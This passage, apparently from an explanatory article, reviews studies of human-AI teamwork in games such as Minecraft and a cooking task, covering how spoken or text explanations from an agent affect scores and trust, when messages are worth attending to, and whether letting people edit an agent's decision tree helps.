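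Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.087), which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of faster adaptation. But the average trend lines run from about 100 to 128 points with explanations and from 118 to 132 without, so the group with explanations was catching up after a lower start. It may have started lower because the messages hindered people at first, or perhaps by chance.

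Speech had a clearer effect on how people felt about their partner. On a seven-point scale, participants who heard explanations rated their bond with the agent 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation. The researchers think that spoken intentions sound like commitments, which this agent can't keep. Its manager chooses a subtask ten times per second, but messages are at least six seconds apart, so the agent can change subtask up to 60 times in the six seconds after an announcement. One participant who received text noticed that, in the last two sessions, the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another. The quality of the computer voice varied between participants' devices and may also have lowered the ratings.

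### Whether a message is worth the attention

Suppose a wrong guess about a partner's next move wastes four seconds, and reading a message takes one. The message saves time only if it lowers the chance of a wrong guess by more than 25 percentage points. A newcomer whose wrong guesses fall from 40% to 10% saves 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 seconds on average. An expert whose wrong guesses fall from 15% to 10% loses 0.8 seconds. This would explain why the experts slowed down in Minecraft, and why there was no gain in the kitchen with an obvious division of labour.

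How much attention an explanation takes also depends on how and when it appears. Arrows on the kitchen floor are close to where the player is already looking. In the study with subtask messages, several people didn't notice the text at the bottom of the screen until late in the experiment. Speech is hard to miss, but people then also notice whenever the agent doesn't do what it announced. An explanation given before the task doesn't distract from it, but can't include what the robot decides later.

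If the robot kept to its announced choice for longer, its messages would be more reliable, but it would respond more slowly when the person did something unexpected. Some participants in the same study wanted to influence the agent's choice, and one complained that they could not tell it to act differently.

Two-way communication can also make a team perform worse. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an agent driven by a language model. Teams in which both partners could send messages performed worse than teams with one-way messages or none. Most participants found messages a burden and relied more on the agent's behaviour than on its words to understand it. The agent wasn't trained by reinforcement learning, but a person cooking under time pressure would have to find time for messages with any partner.

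People can also change the agent between games. In one condition of the 2024 study by Paleja and colleagues, participants edited the agent's decision tree after each game, with no time limit. In the more complex kitchen, they scored higher than people who could only look at the tree. People familiar with decision trees also improved more in that kitchen. In the simpler kitchen, a neural network that nobody could read or edit was still the better partner.
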